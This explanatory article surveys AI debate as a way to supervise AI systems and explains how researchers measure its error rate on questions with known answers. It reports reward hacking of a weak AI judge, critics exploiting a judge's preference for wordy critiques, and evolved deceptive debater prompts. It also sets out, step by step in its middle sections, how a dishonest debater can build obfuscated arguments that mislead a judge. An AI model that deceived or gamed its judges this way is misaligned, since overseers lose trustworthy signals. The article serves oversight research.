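# Measuring how often AI debate goes wrong, using questions with known answers

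## What AI debate is for and how it can fail

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue before a judge, typically for opposing answers, and the judge, a human or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems whose work people can no longer grade. Someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still recognize and reward a good one, but may have no idea whether a proof thousands of pages long deserves a reward. They proposed having a second system, as capable as the first, point out what is wrong with the proof.

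In the basic game, both debaters see the question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then names a winner, and whatever one debater gains the other loses. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge has followed a single line of argument instead of reviewing every consideration for every destination, but that line is informative because each debater had an incentive to steer it toward the other's weakest point.

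*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to the intended use. One system writes a large change to a codebase and a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns a wrong value, the first system traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows until it depends on which version of a library runs in production. A human can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

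AI debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question, but they also offer a mathematical reason for hope. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below 2^100, which are too many for any judge to count. The rules require her to also state the count for the lower half of the range, which determines her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after about 100 rounds they are disputing whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

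Generalizing from such cases, Irving and colleagues show that debate, played perfectly before a judge with modest computing power, can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. A judge who only checks one system's answer can settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and that assumption causes much of the trouble described below.

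### Why nobody can read the error rate off in use

Debate is primarily a training method. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between human players at OpenAI to test the rules, said in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that a single transcript proves little. A win is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser raised every objection worth raising. The hope is that a model rewarded for each win over many debates will learn to give correct answers. After training, the model can answer without a debate. A wrong verdict during training rewards the model for a false answer, which can affect the answers it gives later.

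How often this happens matters to anyone who wants to rely on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to argue to call a debate-trained research system safe. The argument requires an upper limit on the system's error rate and a setting that can tolerate errors at that rate.

In actual use, though, a supervisor cannot compute such a fraction, because they have the transcripts, the verdicts and perhaps the judge's stated confidence, but not the right answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* how misleading the visible quantities can be. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge supplying the reward. They had a reference answer for every problem but used these only for measurement,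 not in the debate training. When the model worked without an opponent, its reward kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell, because it was learning to satisfy the judge. A supervisor without the reference answers would have seen only the rising reward. The researchers also needed the reference answers to find that, when a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and held up through many further training steps.

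Kenton and colleagues point out that where correct answers are known, one would train on them directly, without a judge. Researchers therefore measure debate's error rate on questions that don't need debate. They choose questions whose answers they have established independently, keep the answer key from the judge, and count an error whenever the verdict disagrees with the key. Irving and colleagues did this in their first experiment, using a dataset of handwritten digits in which every image is labeled. Two programs saw an image and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six pixels picked at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the pixels and the dishonest one had to commit to its false digit in advance, the judge was right 88.9% of the time.

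### Obfuscated arguments

The prime-counting debate works because Bob knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted, as he always would with unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what can happen when a debater doesn't know where the error is. They encountered this problem, which they call the obfuscated argument problem, in 2020 while staging debates about physics between people. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which few steps in the argument for it are flawed, and the argument is too large for anyone to find them by working through it in any straightforward way. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

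Barnes and Christiano also require that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that any flaw would have been found by now. Otherwise, the judge could count the failure to demonstrate a flaw against the side that is right.

To the judge, a sound argument can look just like an obfuscated one. It may also be long and collapse if a few steps are wrong, and a dishonest critic can always claim that it contains a mistake somewhere. Spot checks hardly help, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct too. If one step in a thousand is flawed, a judge who checks ten at random will find the flaw one time in a hundred.

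Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long that is the product of two very large primes, which are extremely hard to find. The debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says yes, citing a primality test that can show a number is composite without finding its factors, and that shows RSA-2048 is composite. To prove that the test is trustworthy, the honest debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test always identifies composites correctly. The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X, and makes two separate claims, that there is no prime factor smaller than X and that there is no prime factor larger than X.

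The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But X is chosen so that the factors seem equally likely to lie on either side of it. A debater who could always tell which claim to attack could factor the number, because each correct reply would halve the range in which the smaller prime can lie, and about a thousand replies would identify it. So the honest debater can only say that one of the two claims is wrong, not which one. The dishonest debater can then say the same about the proof of the primality test.

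Barnes and Christiano call this example a "simplistic illustration" and do not believe it would defeat debate in practice. The difference between the two arguments is too easy to see. As Barnes told Filan, the proof behind a primality test is not very long, and finding a mistake in it would be much easier than finding the factors. Failing to find a mistake is therefore evidence for the proof, whereas failing to find a factor is only very weak evidence that none exists. An honest debater might well be able to explain this to the judge, in which case the last requirement would not be met. The example is still useful for anyone measuring error rates, because it shows that knowing the right answer to a question does not make the flaw in a dishonest argument easier to find.

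Their example from formal logic shows how to build such an argument for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a proposition A that neither side can decide and that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. To defend A, the debater picks another such proposition B and asserts "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". If A is true, both hold. If A is false, exactly one fails, and which one depends on B. The debater can split "A implies F" and every later claim in the same way. Each level doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false, so ten levels give 1,024 claims and twenty give more than a million. An honest debater who must choose one branch to contest at each level reaches the false claim after d levels with probability 1/2^d. *An Approach to Technical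 AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise describes the opponent as unable to do better than random guessing.

Outside formal logic, the method for building obfuscated arguments is less exact. The debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. Barnes and her colleagues constructed several such arguments and judged by eye that the method would generalize, but she told Filan that they had not shown this robustly by experiment. If it does generalize, debate is considerably less useful. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate with realistic debaters can verify only arguments that are small compared with the computation available in training, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since designed a protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which obfuscation should lose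 on average, but an honest debater can count on winning only with arguments that hold up under small changes in probability.

### Other ways to reach a wrong verdict

Obfuscation is easy to confuse with simpler failures. A biased judge may reach the wrong verdict even when the honest debater has said everything necessary. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the human tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. AI judges can be biased in other ways. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, the AI judge favored wordy critiques, so the critic's objections grew longer and it was soon winning on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, though it somewhat restricted what the critic could explain. A judge may also be too weak to make use of a debate. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026)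 found that debate improved on consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer without an opponent, only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

The honest debater may also be too weak to find the flaw and explain it in time, even though a better debater could have. Irving and colleagues noted that a debater much stronger than its opponent could get away with lies, and proposed that a single model play both sides. That equalizes knowledge, but the model may still be better at making arguments than at refuting them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) makes the expected benefit of debate conditional on skill at refutation growing along with skill at argument. In a transcript, a weak critic is hard to tell from a victim of obfuscation, since both fail to name the flaw. More training or time helps a weak critic,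 but in the logical construction above, the opponent can cancel out a doubling of the critic's search by adding one more level.

A similar failure occurs when the honest debater knows the refutation but doesn't have room to give it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes questions on which the honest debater must reveal many facts to prove its point, while the dishonest one need only avoid revealing them. It also describes misleading claims that take several rounds to explain away. In either case, the judge may run out of patience before the honest debater finishes. The argument is not obfuscated, because the honest debater could point to the flaw, and a longer debate might be enough.

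Finally, the debaters may not know the answer. Debate is a way to draw out what a model knows, and Barnes told Filan that it won't help a robot that walks off a cliff because it never learned what cliffs are. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify doing so. Obfuscated arguments are a different problem, because both debaters know the conclusion is false but the debate fails to bring that out.

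An error rate lumps all of these together, because the answer key records only that the verdict was wrong. It still sets an upper limit. If debate gives the wrong verdict on 5% of a set of checkable questions, obfuscated arguments cannot have decided more than 5% of those debates. That limit may not carry over to the target questions, the ones without an answer key that debate is meant for. Somebody has already established the answer to a checkable question, often by reasoning short enough to write down. The same reasoning may give the honest debater a short refutation, a demonstration of the flaw that the judge can follow within the debate. Target questions may not offer one, so obfuscated arguments may not be rare there even if the error rate on checkable questions is low.

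## How an error rate is computed from an answer key

Debate's error rate is the number of verdicts that disagree with the answer key, divided by the number of debates. This rate depends on which questions the experimenter picks, what the debaters know that the judge doesn't, and who decides which answer each debater defends.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the design, called sandwiching, in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned her proposal into a working procedure at Anthropic. The researcher picks a task on which an AI model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. One of Cotra's examples is medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with plenty of outdated and false material. People without medical training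 try to get reliable advice from the model by any method except asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. Clinicians assess the result only at the end. The non-experts are in the same position as future supervisors of more capable systems, except that the clinicians can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with an answer key. They used multiple-choice questions from existing datasets, so they could score the participants' answers without asking anyone. This made the experiment much simpler, but it restricted them to questions with one unambiguous answer and prevented them from finding out how well the model would have done under careful expert supervision.

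The participants chatted with a single AI assistant, so this was not a debate. On exam questions from many subjects, people got 57% right alone and 75% with the assistant, while the assistant got at most 66% by itself. On questions about a 5,000-word story, with five minutes to answer, the corresponding figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. Checking the answers against the key also showed that participants were overconfident. Among questions where their combined vote had 99% confidence, the highest the scoring allowed, the vote was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions.

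Sandwiching works only if the non-experts are weaker than the model. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group of five because that person did far better than the others without help. On the exam questions, for example, the excluded participant scored 84% unaided. The researchers acknowledge that excluding these participants makes it harder to see cases where assistance doesn't help.

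In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also used an answer key instead of experts, and replaced the non-experts with weaker language models to save money and time. Experiments of this kind have no human participants. Stronger models argue, a weaker model judges, and the experimenter checks the judge's verdicts against the key.

### Running the debates

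Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Debate needs two answers, so where a dataset offered several options, they kept the right one and picked a wrong one at random. The source of the wrong answers affects the error rate, because some falsehoods are easier to defend than others. For school mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues had a model write 32 solutions as short programs and used one that gave the wrong result, so the dishonest debater defended a mistake a model had actually made. For logic puzzles, they took a correct chain of reasoning and negated its statements.

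Next, the experimenter needs to give the debaters an advantage over the judge. One way is to give them information the judge lacks, such as an article that only they can read. Another is to show everyone the same material and use a less capable model as the judge. The second method is closer to the intended use of debate, in which the supervisor can read everything but can't work out the answer.

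In most of Kenton and colleagues' debates, the two debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously over three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. They could reason privately first, but the judge read only their arguments before picking an answer. Many judges favored the answer in a particular position, either first or second, and this bias was stronger in debates than in the other procedures. If the right answer were always listed first, a judge who favored the first answer would get credit for good judgment. Randomizing the order prevents this.

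The debate error is the share of debates in which the judge picks the wrong answer. If the judge is wrong in 26 of 128 debates, the debate error is about 20%. A judge who flips a coin would have an error of about 50%.

### What to compare the error rate with

An error rate of 20% may be good or bad, depending on how the same judge does without a debate. If the judge also errs on 20% of questions when it sees only the question and the two answers, the debates have not improved its accuracy. If it errs on 45% without them, the debates have cut its error rate by more than half.

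When the experimenter has withheld an article from the judge, a second baseline is the same judge's error rate when it can read the article. This shows how many errors remain when the judge has all the information and nobody is arguing. Kenton and colleagues would have counted it as strong evidence for debate if judges had done significantly better with a debate than alone, and as even stronger evidence if they had done as well with a debate as with the article. This baseline doesn't exist when nothing is hidden from the judge.

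The third baseline is consultancy, in which the judge can question a single consultant but no opponent replies. Kenton and colleagues ran two consultancies per question, with the consultant defending the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. They intended this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the people giving feedback can't tell right answers from wrong ones. They also call it a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for a falsehood half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would be wrong in half of the consultancies, so debate can beat consultancy without being very accurate.

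Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a finer series of comparisons for code and logic puzzles, where a proposer offers a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Asking the judge to solve the puzzle alone shows how hard the puzzle is for it, but not how well it can assess someone else's solution. They therefore had the judge assess the solution by itself, then with the proposer's defense, then with the critic's opening assessment, and finally with the full exchange. The solution was the same each time, so any difference in the verdicts had to come from what else the judge had read.

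### Assigned and open roles

In the debates described so far with two fixed answers, the experimenter assigns one answer to each debater, so one debater always argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, whatever they believe. This setup measures how well a judge can tell truth from falsehood when both have an advocate.

In use, though, a model would normally argue for the answer it considers right, and open roles reproduce this. In the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other has to oppose it, which tests whether the judge notices when the first debater is mistaken. In open consultancy, their judges agreed with the consultant about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Training a model on such verdicts would reinforce its existing mistakes. Elasky and colleagues also let the critic choose,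 so it could endorse a solution it found correct. They consider open consultancy a fairer baseline than the assigned version because the consultant never has to defend an answer it would not have given.

Kenton and colleagues studied open roles by reusing the debates they had run with assigned roles. They asked the debater model each question directly, then treated whichever debater had defended the model's own answer as the one that had chosen its side. The model was right on 88% of the questions with a withheld article, 84% of the text questions without one and 71% of the questions with images. With open roles, therefore, between 12% and 29% of the proposed answers were wrong, compared with the 50% set by design in assigned consultancy.

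A consultant assigned a wrong answer defends it on easy and hard questions alike, while a consultant that chooses its own answer defends a wrong one only when it is mistaken. Judges did worse against mistaken consultants that had chosen their answers than against consultants assigned the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, an error rate measured with assigned answers may be too low for cases where the model is mistaken.

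### Two kinds of wrong verdict

When a proposer puts forward a single answer, the judge can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or rejecting a right one (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. When the judge chooses between two answers with assigned advocates, choosing the wrong one also means rejecting the right one, so there is only one error rate to report.

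Elasky and colleagues point out that, in training, a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward the model should have received.

The overall error rate combines the two, and the combination depends on how often the proposer is wrong. Let w be the share of proposed answers that are wrong, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. Then:

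verdict error = w × a + (1 − w) × r

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (w × a) / (w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − r))

Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If half of 1,000 proposed answers are wrong, the judge accepts 150 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, so it makes 200 mistakes, an error rate of 20%. If only a tenth are wrong, it accepts 30 wrong answers and rejects 90 right ones, and its error rate falls to 12%. The rate falls only because the set contains fewer wrong answers, which the judge misjudges more often than right ones.

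Someone who relies on the accepted answers needs the second formula. When 10% of the proposed answers are wrong, the judge accepts 840 answers, of which 30, or 3.6%, are wrong. When 40% are wrong, it accepts 660, of which 120, or 18.2%, are wrong. In this example, moving from questions that are easy for the model to ones that are hard for it would make the share of accepted answers that are wrong about five times as large, even if the judge still accepted the same fractions of right and wrong answers.

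### Scores that a judge cannot earn by always agreeing

Plain accuracy can rank a judge that accepts every answer above one that catches most of the wrong ones. If a tenth of the proposed answers are wrong, a judge that accepts everything has an error rate of 10%. The judge in the example catches 70% of the wrong answers but has an error rate of 12%. Elasky and colleagues don't use accuracy as their measure for this reason. The share of correct solutions varied across their experiments, and consultancy made judges more inclined to agree with the proposer, so accuracy would not have separated good judgment from a tendency to agree.

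They use macro-F1 instead. It requires four counts: right answers accepted (TP, for true positives), wrong answers rejected (TN, true negatives), wrong answers accepted (FP, false positives) and right answers rejected (FN, false negatives). The judge receives one score for recognizing right answers and another for recognizing wrong ones, and macro-F1 is their plain average:

F1 for right answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

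F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = (F1 for right answers + F1 for wrong answers) / 2

The judge who accepts everything has an F1 score of 0.95 on right answers and zero on wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.47. The judge in the example has F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.54, for a macro-F1 of 0.73.

Kenton and colleagues, in their 2026 training experiments, used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which measures how closely the verdicts track the truth:

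MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 when every verdict is right, −1 when every verdict is wrong, and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. For a judge who accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. The researchers wanted a measure that would fall whether the judge became too lenient or too harsh, because a proposer can learn to exploit a judge's leniency and a critic can learn to exploit its harshness. They took a falling MCC during training as a sign of such exploitation.

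Both scores still depend on how often the proposer is wrong. The table applies all of these measures to the same judge, with false acceptance fixed at 30% and false rejection at 10%.

| Proposed answers that are wrong | Verdict error | Accepted answers that are wrong | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 3.6% | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 40% | 18% | 18.2% | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 20% | 25.0% | 0.80 | 0.61 |

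From the first row to the last, the verdict error gets worse while macro-F1 and the MCC get better. If an experimenter reports the false acceptance and false rejection rates separately, readers can calculate the other measures for whatever share of wrong answers they expect.

### How many questions are enough

The measured error rate is an estimate even when the answer key is perfect, because a different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different number. For an error rate e measured on n questions, the usual 95% confidence interval is about e ± 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n). With an error rate of 20% on 128 questions, the interval is roughly 13% to 27%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

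The interval for the false acceptance rate is wider, since only the wrong answers count toward it. If a tenth of 128 proposed answers are wrong, the estimate is based on about 13 answers, and a measured rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 55%. Small samples are also a problem for a safety argument that depends on an upper limit on the error rate. A judge who made no mistakes on 128 questions could still have a true error rate as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

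Holding several debates on one question reduces the uncertainty in the error rate less than adding questions does. Kenton and colleagues put most questions to the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the two results before computing their intervals. A question that is hard in one order is likely to be hard in the other, so 256 verdicts on 128 questions are not 256 independent observations.

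A comparison between two procedures can be more precise if both use the same questions, because hard questions then count against both. Elasky and colleagues resampled their questions 10,000 times and recomputed the difference between debate and consultancy each time. In two comparisons, debate raised macro-F1 by 14 points. The resulting interval was 10.5 to 17.8 points on 976 programming problems and a wider 6.1 to 22.7 points on 120 visual puzzles. Where they found no gain, they concluded only that any gain was probably smaller than three to five points.

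### What the estimate assumes about target questions

The interval accounts only for sampling error, which is how much the error rate might vary across other samples of similar questions. Target questions differ in kind, so applying the error rate to them requires three further assumptions.

The first assumption is that the key is correct. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a judge that is always right will appear to err on 5%. A judge that shares the key's mistakes will appear more accurate than it is.

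The estimate also assumes that the judge couldn't answer the questions before the debate. Suppose it could already answer 60% of them correctly and errs on 25% of the rest. The measured error rate is then 10%, but it would be 25% on questions the judge couldn't already answer. Testing the judge without the debate shows how large this effect might be, which is another reason to include the baseline.

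Finally, applying the estimate to target questions assumes that debates fail there for the same reasons and in the same proportions. Those proportions vary even among checkable questions. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge picked the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. In 6 of the 12 about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. A more careful judge might have avoided most of the errors about logic puzzles, and better-worded questions might have prevented half of those about misconceptions, but neither change would help an honest debater who cannot find the flaw.

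## Reading comprehension with the passage hidden from the judge

From 2022 to 2024, researchers tested debate mainly with questions about short stories. In most of these experiments, the debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only what they quoted from it. Nearly all the questions came from the QuALITY dataset (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!).

### The QuALITY dataset

QuALITY's articles and stories average about 5,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Paid writers read a whole text and wrote questions with four answer choices, including wrong ones meant to be tempting. Other people then answered the questions, some with unlimited time and some with 45 seconds to look at the text. They also rated whether each question was clear, how much of the text was needed to answer it, and which wrong answer was the most plausible.

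These ratings let experimenters pick questions that are hard but have an agreed answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time answered it correctly and fewer than half of the hurried readers did. They used only science fiction stories, so that judges could not answer from general knowledge.

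Most of the experiments use the "best distractor" as the false answer, which is the wrong option that readers found most plausible. A less plausible option would make the error rate look lower than it is. Khan and colleagues also used it because their debaters were language models whose training encouraged honesty, and these often conceded when they had to defend an obvious falsehood. If the dishonest debater always concedes, the judge is always right, but that doesn't show how the judge would do on questions where the model doesn't know which answer is false. The models conceded less often when they defended the best distractor, because a long story usually contains some lines that seem to support it.

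A judge who can't read the story is also easy to deceive, because a dishonest debater could invent a plot in which its answer is right. The debaters therefore mark their quotations, and a program searches the story for the same words. Khan and colleagues used a program that required an exact match except for punctuation and capitalization, and they told the judge to trust only the quotations the program had verified. The program doesn't check whether a quotation means what the debater claims.

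### Debates between people

The earliest of these experiments, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit from debate. It followed up an earlier null result, in which judges had read one argument for each answer, by having professional writers add counterarguments. Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes per judgment and could look at the story themselves. When they also had extracts chosen by the writers but no arguments, they answered 74.8% of the questions correctly and 17.5% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. With the arguments and counterarguments added, they answered 72.2% correctly and 20.7% incorrectly. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75%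 sure. About 13% of answers were then wrong with or without the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues gave the extracts to both groups because the earlier experiment had shown that extracts improved accuracy, so their result concerns only what the arguments added to the extracts.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the whole story from the judges and obtained the first positive result with this dataset. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop, losing a little of their score for each extra round. In consultancy, the single consultant had twice as much space. The researchers also ran both procedures with GPT-4 replacing the human debaters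 and consultants, but always used human judges.

| Procedure | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% |
| Debate between AI models | 87 | 78% |
| Consultancy with an AI model | 76 | 80% |

The ten-point difference between the two human procedures was significant (p = 0.04), but the AI procedures did not differ significantly from each other. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and 35% of the quoted material in its debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

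Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why they found a benefit and Parrish and colleagues did not. Judges in the Michael study could not skim the story and ignore the debaters, and could ask for clarification. The debaters also had to expect another round in which the opponent might expose a lie.

Michael and colleagues then read the debates that judges had decided wrongly, about two dozen, and labeled the causes, often several for one debate. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply. In consultancies, the most common cause of wrong decisions, at 52%, was that the consultant had kept the key evidence from the judge. They describe this as obfuscation, but it differs from an obfuscated argument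 because the consultant knows which lines of the story to avoid, and an opponent who had read it could quote them.

### Debates between language models

By the following year, language models could debate well enough to help judges. Khan and colleagues ran three-round debates in which GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a model that hadn't read the story picked the most persuasive. They tested 21 human judges on 47 questions and collected 953 verdicts from debates and consultancies. The judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. It got 92.5% right when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between seeing only the question and answers and reading the story.

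Human judges were also fairly good at knowing when to trust a debate. Discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and cut the error rate from 12% to 6%.

Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters' skill by using four language models and different ways of selecting or improving arguments. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is encouraging for debate as a training method.

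Training debaters had smaller effects. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 as debater and judge at the same time. The debater learned from the judge's preferences and the judge from the answer key. Each debater wrote one statement without seeing the other's. On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training. A judge that saw no debate stayed at about 67%, even after training on the same questions, so debate cut the error rate from about 33% to about 22%. However, Radhakrishnan saw no strong relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy.

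In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on two-round debates against itself and rewarded it according to the judge's confidence in its answer. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. The judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher after the debaters' training. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

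These models are now several generations old, so their accuracy figures are not a guide to how current models would perform. The method remained in use. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) left their models unchanged and evolved the instructions given to the debaters. They started with 35 prompts in seven families, including logic, flattery and deception. In each of 20 generations, the prompts competed, the worse half of each family dropped out, and a language model wrote variations on the survivors. The seventh family, made up of deliberately inept prompts and selected for failure, served as a control.

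Reedi and colleagues compared scoring prompts by how often they persuaded the judge with scoring them by how often the judge reached the right answer. Prompts selected for persuasion lost less accuracy on new questions than those selected for right answers in ten of the twelve combinations of model size and number of questions, by as much as 13.94 percentage points. Some of these comparisons used only three questions, and the false answer was the option listed after the right one, not the best distractor. The results are therefore better evidence about how to select debaters than about how often debate fails. One run selected for persuasion also gives reason for caution, because its deceptive prompts had overtaken the logical ones by the last two generations.

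### Nine tasks with and without a hidden passage

Debate that succeeds when a story is hidden from the judge may not succeed when the judge can see everything. The broadest comparison is the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. In three of its nine datasets, the debaters had a text that the judge could not read. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and a special version of GPQA (very hard science questions written by specialists).

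In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These six were the ordinary version of GPQA, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PrOntoQA (logic puzzles), school mathematics problems based on GSM8K, and MMMU (college-level questions with images). Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and four models were the judges.

When answers were assigned, debate beat consultancy in every comparison. The table compares debate with the same judge answering alone. The right-hand column excludes questions with images.

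| Judge | Passage hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images, and debate made no significant difference on them. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges when nothing is hidden, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. They conclude that debate gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro little or no advantage over answering alone. On questions where the debate hid a passage from the judge, every judge did best when it was allowed to read the passage.

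Khan and colleagues had seen the same pattern on a smaller scale. When GPT-4 models both debated and judged without hidden information, debate did worse than the best ordinary prompting on nine of ten datasets. Debates between stronger GPT-4 models also did not help Claude 2 as a judge.

The judges' training may account for part of this. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their models were trained far more on answering questions than on assessing arguments, and that training them to judge might help. They also found that asking judges to reason step by step either didn't change their accuracy or lowered it, perhaps because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments.

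Debate had a clearer advantage over consultancy when the AI model chose its own answer. Judges in a debate were much more likely to notice when the model had chosen wrongly, though somewhat less accurate when it had chosen correctly. But on the tasks with hidden passages, open consultancy produced more correct verdicts overall. The model was seldom wrong on those questions, so judges lost little by agreeing with it.

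GPQA appears in both groups, so comparing its two versions helps show what the hidden text contributes. In the version with hidden text, both debaters read an expert's explanation of the right answer and quote from it. The honest debater has a correct argument already written, and the judge can trust the quotations. In the ordinary version, the honest debater has to work out the argument itself. When Khan and colleagues tried GPQA with GPT-4, they noticed that the debaters often didn't know enough to argue persuasively.

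Target questions resemble the ordinary version because no expert has written an explanation of the answer. On average, debate helped the suitable judges in the group of datasets that includes the explanation, and helped them little or not at all in the group without it. Those averages also cover other datasets, so they do not isolate the effect of the explanation.

### Hidden information as a substitute for ability

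Khan and colleagues recommended hiding the passage instead of using a weaker judge, because a judge that sees the whole passage can ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge. Hiding the passage also lets researchers use the best available model as the judge. Michael and colleagues argue that judging without the passage resembles supervising an AI system that knows far more than its supervisor.

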